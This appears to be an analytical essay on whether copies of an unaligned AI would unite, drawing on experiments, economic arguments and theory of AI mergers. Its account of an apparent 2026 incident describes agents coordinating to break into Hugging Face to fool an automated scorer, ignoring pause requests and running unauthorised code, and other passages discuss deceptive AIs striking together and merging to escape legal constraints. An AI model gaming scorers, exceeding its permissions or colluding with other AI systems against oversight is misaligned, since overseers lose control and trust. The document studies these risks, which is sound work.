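A small amount of training could shift how often the models accepted an identical substitute to anywhere between 11% and 95%. If this carries over to more capable systems, developers could unintentionally produce something like Shulman's willingness to be deleted, or its opposite. Without the added training, the models accepted the unrelated substitute somewhat more often than the identical one, so they showed no preference for a copy.

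These are answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The scenario also specified that the identical deployment had the same objective. The experiment therefore shows how a model's idea of itself affects its attitude to replacement when the goal is already shared. It doesn't show that copies share a goal, or what two of them would do if both kept running and needed the same electricity.

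### How copies come to want different things

A prompt can change what a language model prefers. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two open-weight models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to calculate how much each model valued each task. They also measured preferences under prompts that gave the model a persona. The task values of an "evil" persona were almost unrelated to those of the default assistant, even though both used the same weights. The correlation was −0.146, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

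Gilg and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked how much the default assistant liked a task. The same pattern also predicted the evil persona's preferences, though weakly, with a correlation of 0.243. When the model chose between two tasks, the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for one and weakened it for the other. Averaged over six personas, the model chose the task with the strengthened pattern about 95% of the time, and chose that same task about 5% of the time when they did the opposite. The personas therefore seem to represent goodness in partly the same way while disagreeing about what is good. The researchers found no clear evidence of a common set of preferences underlying all the personas.

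This is good evidence that the same weights don't guarantee the same preferences, but weaker evidence that copies of an unaligned AI would be divided. Copies can prefer different tasks without being in conflict, like a cook and a gardener who work for the same household. A more capable system might also keep one long-term goal while playing many roles.

Even under a fixed persona, answers vary between runs. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that repeated runs mostly agreed, but agreed less about what the model itself would choose than about what is socially appropriate. When a GPT model was given a persona, the share of its personal choices that allowed a preference to prevail rose from 13.6% to 26.4%, while the share for its judgements of social norms rose only from 9.7% to 10.1%. A system's answers about norms are therefore a poor guide to how stable its own choices are, and unity among copies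 depends on those choices.

Memory adds another source of difference. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that simultaneous instances of the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. Copies that want the same thing can fix this by sharing what they know. Long experience is a greater danger to unity because it can change what a copy wants, as in Shulman's value drift. Later training can do the same, and it also changes the weights. If one customer trains a copy to maximise sales and another trains a copy to minimise legal risk, the two copies may no longer agree about much.

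### Hubinger's homogeneous population

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that such differences would probably be minor. He expected the first advanced AI systems to have similar designs and, above all, similar degrees of alignment.

Hubinger's reasons were mostly economic. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so its developer can afford many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license a copy than to train a competitor. Those that compete, such as governments worried about national security, will imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will then use the first system to help build its successors, which will tend to inherit its alignment or lack of it. He concluded that AI systems would find it easy to coordinate, and that deceptive ones could wait and turn on people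 all at once.

A critic replied that the systems might share algorithms but not the data used to adapt them to particular tasks. The critic added that people are also built alike and still fail to reach agreements, and that even identical systems could conflict if they had indexical preferences. Hubinger agreed that AI systems would have some indexical preferences, at least when they served people who have them. But he thought that once a system is general enough, further training mostly specifies which task to do and leaves its underlying aim unchanged.

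The persona results favour the critic for present models, because a prompt alone can rearrange those models' preferences. The results don't refute Hubinger, who was arguing about more general systems with stable aims. The critic also asked why misaligned systems should all be misaligned in the same direction. Copying explains why instances of one model would be, but models from rival developers could end up with different accidental goals even if they were trained the same way.

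Homogeneity also creates a problem for the objection from unity. Hubinger inferred from homogeneity that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to coexist. If he is right, the contest in Christiano's example, between an unaligned AI with 1% of the resources and people with aligned AI, will probably never take place. The objection applies only if unaligned systems are similar to each other but the world's AI systems as a whole are not. This could happen if, for example, one developer's widely copied model were misaligned and its competitors' models were not.

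### Whether copies favour one another

Copies with different goals might still help one another, as relatives often do. Recent experiments have found favouritism between AI agents, but it depends much more on what the agents are told than on which model they run.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five model families, with one model per family. The agents had to agree on a leader or on which members to remove, and none gained by supporting its own family. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times and scored how closely the agents' voting blocs matched the families. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

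When agents couldn't see which model the others were, the score was between 0.02 and 0.08, so copies of the same model failed to band together even though each group contained several. When Del Giudice and colleagues displayed the model names, the score rose to between 0.24 and 0.76. Blocs followed the displayed names even when these were false, and arbitrary colour labels also produced blocs. In the purely cooperative tasks, where all agents were assigned the same objective, displaying the names split them into factions and reduced the success rate from 96% to 81%.

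In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) argues that agents favour their own group because they have seen its members favour one another. Agents from 18 models played ten rounds of a game in which they shared out points, in about 4,400 simulated societies with arbitrary groups. When Chen scripted the earlier rounds so that everyone shared equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When agents saw their own group favour the other group, they did the same. These agents were conforming to behaviour they had observed, and a common goal would not have reversed so easily.

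The evidence that models are more easily influenced by models from their own family is weak. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 16.4% of the time when the majority came from their own family. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.0864), although 10 of the 12 models went along with their own family more often. The rate was also 16.4% when the majority came from a group to which the model had been arbitrarily assigned, so sharing a family had no more effect than sharing a meaningless label.

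Telling a model that the other player is a copy can even reduce cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round game in which each could put up to ten points per round into a common pool. They told each model either that it was playing against itself, which was false, or that it was playing against "another AI agent". Each pairing played 100 games per condition. When told it was facing itself, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round if both players had been instructed to prioritise collective welfare, and about 3 points more if both had been instructed to be selfish.

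Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasoning. After these changes, all but two of the 36 differences they measured were smaller than one point. The disposition is not much like a shared goal, because it changes direction with the instructions and shrinks this much when the prompts are revised.

### Cooperation without a shared goal

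Similar agents sometimes cooperate without caring about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who expects a near-copy opponent to make the same choice may therefore cooperate out of self-interest.

Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, you can expect 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning is controversial, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's.

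In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in this game. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%.

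The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and how likely both players were to choose alike, and rarely about the two players' combined welfare. The experiment is therefore a fairly clear case of similar behaviour without a shared goal, as far as written reasoning reliably shows why the models chose as they did.

Cooperation of this kind may not extend to large groups. Kundu and colleagues found it much harder to achieve with more than two players, and their mathematical model may explain why. If each of n players believes that, were it to change strategy, each other player would do the same with probability b, then in equilibrium a player's payoff can fall short of what the best common strategy would give by up to 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range between its best and worst payoffs. When b is between 0 and 1, this maximum shortfall grows with the number of players.

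At b = 0.95, this limit is 5% for two players and more than 99% for a hundred, so a hundred players are guaranteed almost nothing. Exact copies with b = 1 lose nothing in the symmetric games that the model covers, even if each cares only about its own payoff. But copies that differ slightly in their instructions or memories have only the weaker guarantee, unless they also rank outcomes the same way. A copy that shares the others' ranking has no reason to defect, even if it expects them to choose differently, because it would gain nothing it values at their expense.

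## Which coordination costs a shared goal removes

Copies that rank all outcomes the same way have no reason to lie to one another, shirk or hold out for a better deal. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argued that large organisations lose much of their efficiency to these behaviours. Owners pay auditors because they can't take a manager's word for where the money went. Job applicants spend years earning qualifications, partly to prove an ability they already have. In what economists call a market for lemons, buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer low prices and the owners of good cars don't sell.

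Copies of one AGI would avoid almost all of these costs. If efficiency were the only concern, Dai saw no reason why they shouldn't run the whole economy.

### Honest customers

Dai's clearest example is a monopolist that doesn't know what each customer would pay. Suppose a company is the only maker of a machine that costs $1,000 to build, and five workshops could each use one. The workshops value it at $10,000, $8,000, $5,000, $4,000 and $3,000. The company can't tell which workshop is which, so it has to charge them all the same price.

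| Price | Machines sold | Company's profit | Workshops' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| $8,000 | 2 | $14,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| $5,000 | 3 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| $4,000 | 4 | $12,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |
| $3,000 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |

The company earns most by charging $8,000. Three workshops then go without a machine that is worth more to them than it costs to build, and $9,000 of a possible $25,000 is lost. If the company knew what the machine was worth to each workshop, it could charge each one a penny less than that and sell all five. But it can't find out by asking, because every workshop would name a low figure.

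If copies with the same goal ran the company and the workshops, the company could ask the workshops how much they need the machines. A workshop would gain nothing by understating its need, because it would care how much good the machines do, not who pays. The company would build all five, and the price would matter only for accounting.

A similar loss occurs when one monopolist supplies another. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers buy 12 − P thousand units at a price of P dollars. One firm makes an essential part and another sells the finished product. The first earns most by charging $6 for the part, and the second then earns most by charging $9 for the product. They sell 3,000 units and earn $27,000 between them. A merged firm would charge $6, sell 6,000 units and earn $36,000, and customers would also be better off. Human-run monopolies can merge too, but Dai thought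 the cost of running the larger organisation limits how far they can go.

These savings arise only in dealings between copies. An AI with 1% of the world's resources would do much of its business with outsiders, and a human-run workshop bargaining with it would still understate how much the workshop could pay. A human-owned firm staffed with copies of one aligned assistant would make the same internal savings. Shared goals therefore give an unaligned AI an advantage over such firms only to the extent that it can organise more activity internally than they can.

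### The costs that Shah thought would remain

In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah told Dai he found the argument quite compelling for human-level AGI that tries to do what a person wants. But he thought it left out the difficulty of moving information around an organisation, whose parts know different things and have different skills even if they all want the same outcome.

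In Shah's experience of working in large companies, the problem was that whatever plan the company had was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. He thought it might be most efficient for even perfectly loyal workers not to know the full plan, since explaining it to everyone could take more effort than it saved.

Dai replied that costs of this kind don't stop a company from growing. He used Hanson's "divisions" model, in which each division of a company operates like a separate firm. The chief executive only looks for the rare cases where divisions gain by acting together, for example by selling to one another at cost. Nobody in one division has to understand what the others are doing. If the divisions communicate no more than separate firms would, the merged company shouldn't do worse than those firms, and it does better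 whenever the chief executive finds a case where acting together helps.

Shah pointed out that the merged company would lose the competition that shows which firms are good at their work, because its divisions would survive or fail together. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts for each division and close any that lost money, although it may be hard to judge how much a loss-making division helps the others. Shah had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, so the company would have no other supplier even if the division were inefficient. He guessed that the effect was small, and by the end of the exchange he was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost firms more than the other problems do.

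*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gives more weight to the loss of outside feedback. In its example, copies of Google's chief executive replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and pass on what they learn to a central copy. Such firms would probably grow much larger than today's. But internal planning needs an external measure of success, which profits and losses provide, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. The conflict of interest between owners and managers would also worsen, because managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now. The author was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

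The feedback problem is least serious for a party as small as the AI in Christiano's example. With 1% of the world's resources, it would still get feedback from competitors, customers and market prices. It would lose this feedback only after taking over most of the economy, when the contest would be largely over.

Shah and Dai agreed that the savings wouldn't apply to an economy of separate AI services, each optimised for one task, because those services would probably have conflicting interests. Dai took this as a reason to expect competition to replace the services with copies of a single AGI.

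Shah and Dai disagreed about whether the law would allow companies to grow so large. Shah thought existing institutions would continue to stop them, so he saw the main danger as a government using AGI to escape its voters' control. Dai expected rivalry between countries to weaken those institutions. He recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs, but admitted that this also showed the risk of predicting the future from theory.

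### Secrets and sacrifices

A commenter on Dai's post noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made many of the same points in his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that an AI system's modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so the system could avoid many of the inefficiencies of human organisations. He also wrote that "having perfectly loyal parts" would help an AI pursue long-range secret plans, since there would be no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

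Secrecy may matter more to the strategy-stealing assumption than savings on auditors and contracts, because it could make an AI grow faster for years instead of giving it a one-time efficiency gain.

A group with a shared goal can also ask more of its members. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper on superorganisms, Hanson quotes an example about war in which one power could destroy another with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but no worse than an ordinary day for copies that treat deletion and replacement as routine. People would struggle to copy that strategy, however capable their AI systems were.

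### Matching values and poor coordination

Hanson accepted that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but thought the improvement might be small. He argued that even creatures with perfectly matched values could coordinate quite poorly, because many other factors affect coordination. Dai later said this remark was why he remained somewhat unsure of his own argument. He had looked for a place where Hanson listed the other factors and asked Hanson about them, but got no answer.

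Suppose two copies of an AI with the same goal are building halves of a bridge, and each must choose metric or imperial parts. The bridge is worth 10 if both choose metric, 6 if both choose imperial and nothing if the halves don't fit. If each expects the other to choose imperial, neither can do better by switching alone, even though both would prefer a metric bridge.

This is a bad Nash equilibrium, where neither copy does better by changing only its own choice. Dai included such equilibria among the costs that differing values cause, but the copies here have identical values. Their shared goal makes the problem easy to solve, because one copy can say "metric" and the other has no reason to doubt it. They still need a working channel, and the message has to arrive before the other copy orders its parts.

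Hanson argued from evolution and human organisations that sharing values is hard on large scales. Values are more closely integrated within one brain than across a family or species, and within a firm than across a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and finding and correcting the resulting differences in values may take a lot of work. He also doubted that a large mind's values can be separated neatly from the rest of it and stored in every part, like a small file.

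The pattern is weaker evidence about digital copies than about people, because a group of copies may start with identical values, which a firm can't give its employees on their first day. The main coordination cost for copies is preventing their values from drifting later.

Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains that Shulman attributed to shared values. Before being copied, an emulation could agree on how much money each copy would get and accept that a copy's life would end when it could no longer pay to continue. The copies would already need property rights to protect them from other emulations, so extending those rights to dealings among themselves would cost little. Hanson concluded that shared values might make organisations somewhat larger, but wouldn't produce one that spanned civilisation.

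This is his strongest point against the unity objection. If contracts and property already provide most of the benefit, people who disagree can get most of it, and unity adds only the rest. Dai's machine example shows part of what unity adds, since a contract doesn't make a workshop reveal what it would have paid.

### Knowledge and processing limits

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because no single mind can collect the knowledge scattered through an economy. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect AI to turn more of this local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and to let a headquarters use more of that data. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customers wanted peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's central systems can now identify them from sales records.

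Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of their N businesses. Joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. Without headquarters, the manager can obtain a fraction α of what the two could achieve with that manager's business alone. When the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

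With ten businesses and an α of 0.2, joint direction has to multiply the value of effort by only about 1.24 if headquarters can process all ten, but by about 2.5 if it can process five. In the model, ownership matters because people put more effort into a business they own. Copies with a shared goal wouldn't need this incentive, but their headquarters could still be unable to process everything the copies know.

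Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think some decisions would stay local even if AI made all of them. Trading programs run close to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. An AI on Mars would have to act on its own judgement even if it had exactly the same goals as its copies on Earth.

Language-model agents sometimes perform worse in teams than alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two studies from 2025. Cemri and colleagues found that multi-agent systems frequently fail to beat strong single agents and can be less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found that their single search agent did better than versions with several agents.

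Conflicting goals probably don't explain these results, since such teams normally work on one task for one user. The mixed teams that Del Giudice and colleagues tested also did worse when the agents could see one another's model names, even in tasks where they all had the same objective. A single agent also has an advantage over a team of its own copies, because it doesn't have to explain anything to itself. But this comparison matters less for a job too large for one agent.

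### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of hacking ability and had meant each to work alone. No human told them to attack Hugging Face. The fullest account of how they cooperated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

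The group was nearly a population of copies, since about 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with tasks that proved impossible. One agent found a way to leave a public request for help, and others began to reply. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

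Most of the agents' joint work was an attempt to cheat. They already knew how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it that would work for all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents organised quickly. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and much more of its budget left. METR estimates that the newer agent then sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. When the list of messages became too long to read comfortably, some set up personal mailboxes.

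The agents did nearly all of this without bargaining. METR found only a few explicit trades, and most agents shared what they had learned even when this did nothing for their own tasks. METR also looked for free-riding, such as an agent working only on its own task while urging others to do the work that benefited everyone. It noticed none, although agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks. This fits Dai's picture of copies that can simply tell each other the truth.

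Other coordination costs remained. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked everyone to leave its work alone, then found that somebody had changed it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work, and concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

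Copies may have no reason to lie to each other, but they still need to know who sent each message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

The whole effort also rested on the agents' mistaken belief that OpenAI's scorer checked how they had found their answers. They had read a paper describing a stricter scorer, and the belief spread among them. In fact, they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Agents that communicate honestly pass on sincere errors as easily as facts, and copies of one model may be especially likely to make the same error.

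METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had distracted them. The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself within days, but not how efficiently the group worked.

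The attack also offers weak evidence about whether such a group can survive the loss of its leaders. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators may not explain the drop, because many ordinary members stopped too, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

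### Why so many agents joined

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. These agents were a selected group, since most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used the board. The 700 agents that joined the attack were a little under 60% of those that used the board at any time during the period. The agents on the board were also working on similar problems. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

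METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 participants gave in their written reasoning during the hour when most agents joined. A participant could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
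| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

Nearly all the agents expected to find something that would help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. We would expect this if each agent had the indexical goal "that my attempt scores well". Every agent could benefit from knowledge of the scorer without reducing what was available to the others. Agents with such goals can cooperate fully on a project of this kind and still come into conflict over something that only one of them can have.

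So the participation rate is weak evidence of unity. It is better evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale without unity when they share a problem and can communicate freely. The same could be true of aligned assistants with different principals.

The agents' willingness to take risks for one another is more informative. Some projects depended on agents running experiments that could ruin their own attempts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing its task, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The group would lose 0.1 expected successes and gain 0.3. A united agent would run the experiment, while an agent that cared only about its own score would refuse. An agent with no chance of success would lose nothing by agreeing, whatever its goal.

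Many of the volunteers thought they were in that last position, because they had seen an answer obtained in the wrong way and believed the scorer would disqualify them. METR found that recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily, arguing that they had no score to lose. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be near zero. Another had invented one kind of experiment but cancelled its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk to its task seemed greater than the benefit.

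A few cases are harder to explain by self-interest. Shortly before finishing, some agents left scripts that would send information to the others afterwards. The scripts could have spoiled these agents' own results and could not benefit them. One agent called this altruistic in its reasoning, which suggests some concern for the other agents. It also suggests that the agent distinguished their interests from its own, which a fully united copy would have no reason to do.

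Training may be the source of this helpfulness. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication began when this training carried over to other settings. It also found that agents adopted one another's goals too readily. One agent had decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but did so when another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. An agent this easily persuaded may look united with the group while it is reading the group's messages, but stop helping when somebody else gives it different instructions.

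METR's account also has limitations. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They warned that it made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it studied and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

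Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left the message board's projects alone. It also reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. So some of these near-copies worked against the others without being bribed.

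## How AI systems with different goals could merge

Unaligned AI systems from different developers could easily have different goals, but they could still unite by replacing themselves with a single system. In his 2008 message on trading and merging, Dai proposed that two AI systems could create a third that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets.

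The AI systems would need to check the successor only once, while building it, whereas the owners of merged companies must keep watching their managers. Dai expected this check to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a single AI.

The process has three steps:

1. The systems agree on a compromise, including how much weight each goal gets. Neither will accept less than it expects to get without a deal.
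2. They build the successor together, in a place that both can monitor, and each verifies that it will pursue the agreed goal.
3. They transfer their resources to the successor, perhaps a little at a time, and shut down.

Systems that can rewrite their own goals could instead all adopt the compromise and keep running. Dai thought this would work just as well if somebody, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. But he noted that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

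Dai returned to merging in 2019 in reply to Hanson, who had suggested that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots used the same law among themselves as with people. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AI systems able to merge would need no law to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions to protect people would probably be futile. This is most worrying once AI systems hold most of the world's resources, since a merged AI with 1% of them would still have to buy from people and deal with their courts.

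### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports Dai's choice of a weighted average. Suppose several parties want to combine their utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ into a single function U. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each party chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, and so does the successor.
- They all assign the same probabilities to events.
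- Whenever every party considers one option at least as good as another, the successor does too.

If these conditions hold, then

U = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where none of the weights a₁, …, aₙ is negative and the constant b makes no difference to any decision.

*Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* (Diffractor, 2022) gives a related result for bargains. It plots every available outcome on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. The parties can also choose lotteries between outcomes, so the possibilities fill a region without dents. The outcomes on its upper right edge are Pareto-optimal, which means that neither party can do better without the other doing worse. At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and its slope gives the weights. If Bob loses 3 units for each unit that Alice gains along the line, Alice's weight is three times Bob's.

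Every efficient bargain therefore maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but this result doesn't determine which bargain they should choose. The weights also depend on how each party measures utility. If Alice multiplied all her scores by 100, she would still make the same choices, but her weight would have to be divided by 100 to keep the bargain unchanged.

AIs with different goals can often merge well by building a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of those goals. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples, and together they have 50 tonnes of one alloy and 50 tonnes of another. A tonne of the first alloy makes two boxes of paperclips or one box of staples, and a tonne of the second makes one box of paperclips or two of staples. If each AI took half of each alloy, they would make 75 boxes of paperclips and 75 of staples. A successor that weights the two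 goals equally would use each alloy for what it makes best and produce 100 boxes of each. It would do the same with any weight on paperclips between one third and two thirds, so the AIs wouldn't need to settle the weights exactly. They could get the same result by trading alloys, but if they merged, they wouldn't have to bargain over each exchange and make sure that both sides delivered.

### Why one side may get everything

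Now suppose that all 100 tonnes are the same and that each tonne makes one box of either product. Let w be the weight on paperclips and p the number of boxes of paperclips. The successor maximises

wp + (1 − w)(100 − p).

If w is 0.51, this equals 49 + 0.02p, which is highest when p is 100, so the successor makes only paperclips. If w is 0.49, it makes only staples. If w is 0.5, it is indifferent between all divisions, and a tiny difference in manufacturing cost could determine which one it chooses.

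The parties can fix this with a lottery that determines which goal the successor will pursue. With even odds, each expects 50 boxes, and a party with a stronger bargaining position can demand better odds. But whoever loses the draw will want to back out, so both should hand over their resources before it is held. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) allows for such a lottery. The jointly owned machine generates a random number before it receives any information, uses the number to choose a policy and never switches.

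With goals like these, a rule that splits the metal equally would serve both parties as well as the lottery. With other goals, an equal split would give both parties nothing. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines that each AI gets 1 unit of utility if its product takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe and nothing otherwise. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. If the parties can predict which goal that is, the party with the other goal won't agree to merge.

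Dai saw a problem for standard decision theory here, because an agent that maximises expected utility can't rank a coin toss between two outcomes above both of them. He concluded that two rational AI systems might be able to merge only into an irrational one. Holding the lottery before the successor has a goal avoids this problem, because the successor then maximises expected utility for whichever goal was drawn.

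The parties still have to agree on the odds. One well-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose that in the case with identical metal, a war would leave enough for 20 boxes of paperclips and 40 of staples. A deal would save enough metal for another 40 boxes. The parties share this gain equally, so the expected output is 40 boxes of paperclips and 60 of staples. A lottery with a 40% chance of choosing paperclips achieves this.

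If the staple AI builds a weapon that would reduce the paperclips left after a war to zero, without reducing the number of staples left, the same calculation gives paperclips only a 30% chance. The staple AI benefits from the weapon even though nobody uses it. Diffractor describes later work by Harsanyi on this problem, in which each side chooses its threats to improve its bargaining position. The best threat matters much more to the opponent than to the side making it, and the opponent can't avoid it. Merging might therefore prevent a war while still rewarding those who prepare for one, and the preparations use up some of what the merger saves.

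### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on probabilities. In his first message, Dai suggested averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities, but two months later he described a case where this fails. In that case, two AI systems find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units. Each is 90% confident that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

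If they stayed separate, each system would try its own combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor with the average of their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance and expect 1.35 units from trying either one. It would leave the safe alone, so the original systems would foresee this and refuse to merge.

Critch worked out what a jointly owned machine should do when its owners have different beliefs. After observing o, it should choose the action that maximises

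w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂.

Here w₁ is the first party's initial weight, and P₁(o) is the probability that its original beliefs assigned to the observations, given the machine's actions. E₁ is the utility the party would expect from the action after updating its beliefs on the observations. The second party's terms are defined the same way. A party's weight therefore grows relative to the other's if its beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

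Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the first thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow while the second thinks there is a 30% chance. If it rains, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.3, or 3 to 1. If it doesn't rain, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.7, or 1 to 7. Both parties like this arrangement in advance because each expects, by its own forecast, that its share of the total weight will rise from 50% to about 69% on average.

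Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights can leave people with different beliefs worse off. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can't give both of them 27. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights wouldn't shift and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

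The same idea would help with Dai's safe. The successor could try both combinations and give the contents to the party whose combination worked, so each party would expect at least 2.7 units.

The shifts can become extreme. Suppose the two parties give rain the same 90% and 30% chances every day, regardless of earlier weather. After ten rainy days in a row, the ratio reaches 59,049 to 1, and the losing party has a strong reason to leave. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if people are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Merging makes the agreement easier to maintain because the original systems have shut down and can't take their resources back.

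Critch's theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she ought to learn from him, and she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for that evidence. Critch left open how to arrange such trades and how to stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs, their goals or what they could get without a deal.

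### Can AI systems verify one another's goals?

Present AI systems have no explicit utility function. A neural network's preferences depend on billions of parameters and can change with the prompt. So two such systems have no formulas to average, which is a serious objection to merging as Dai first described it.

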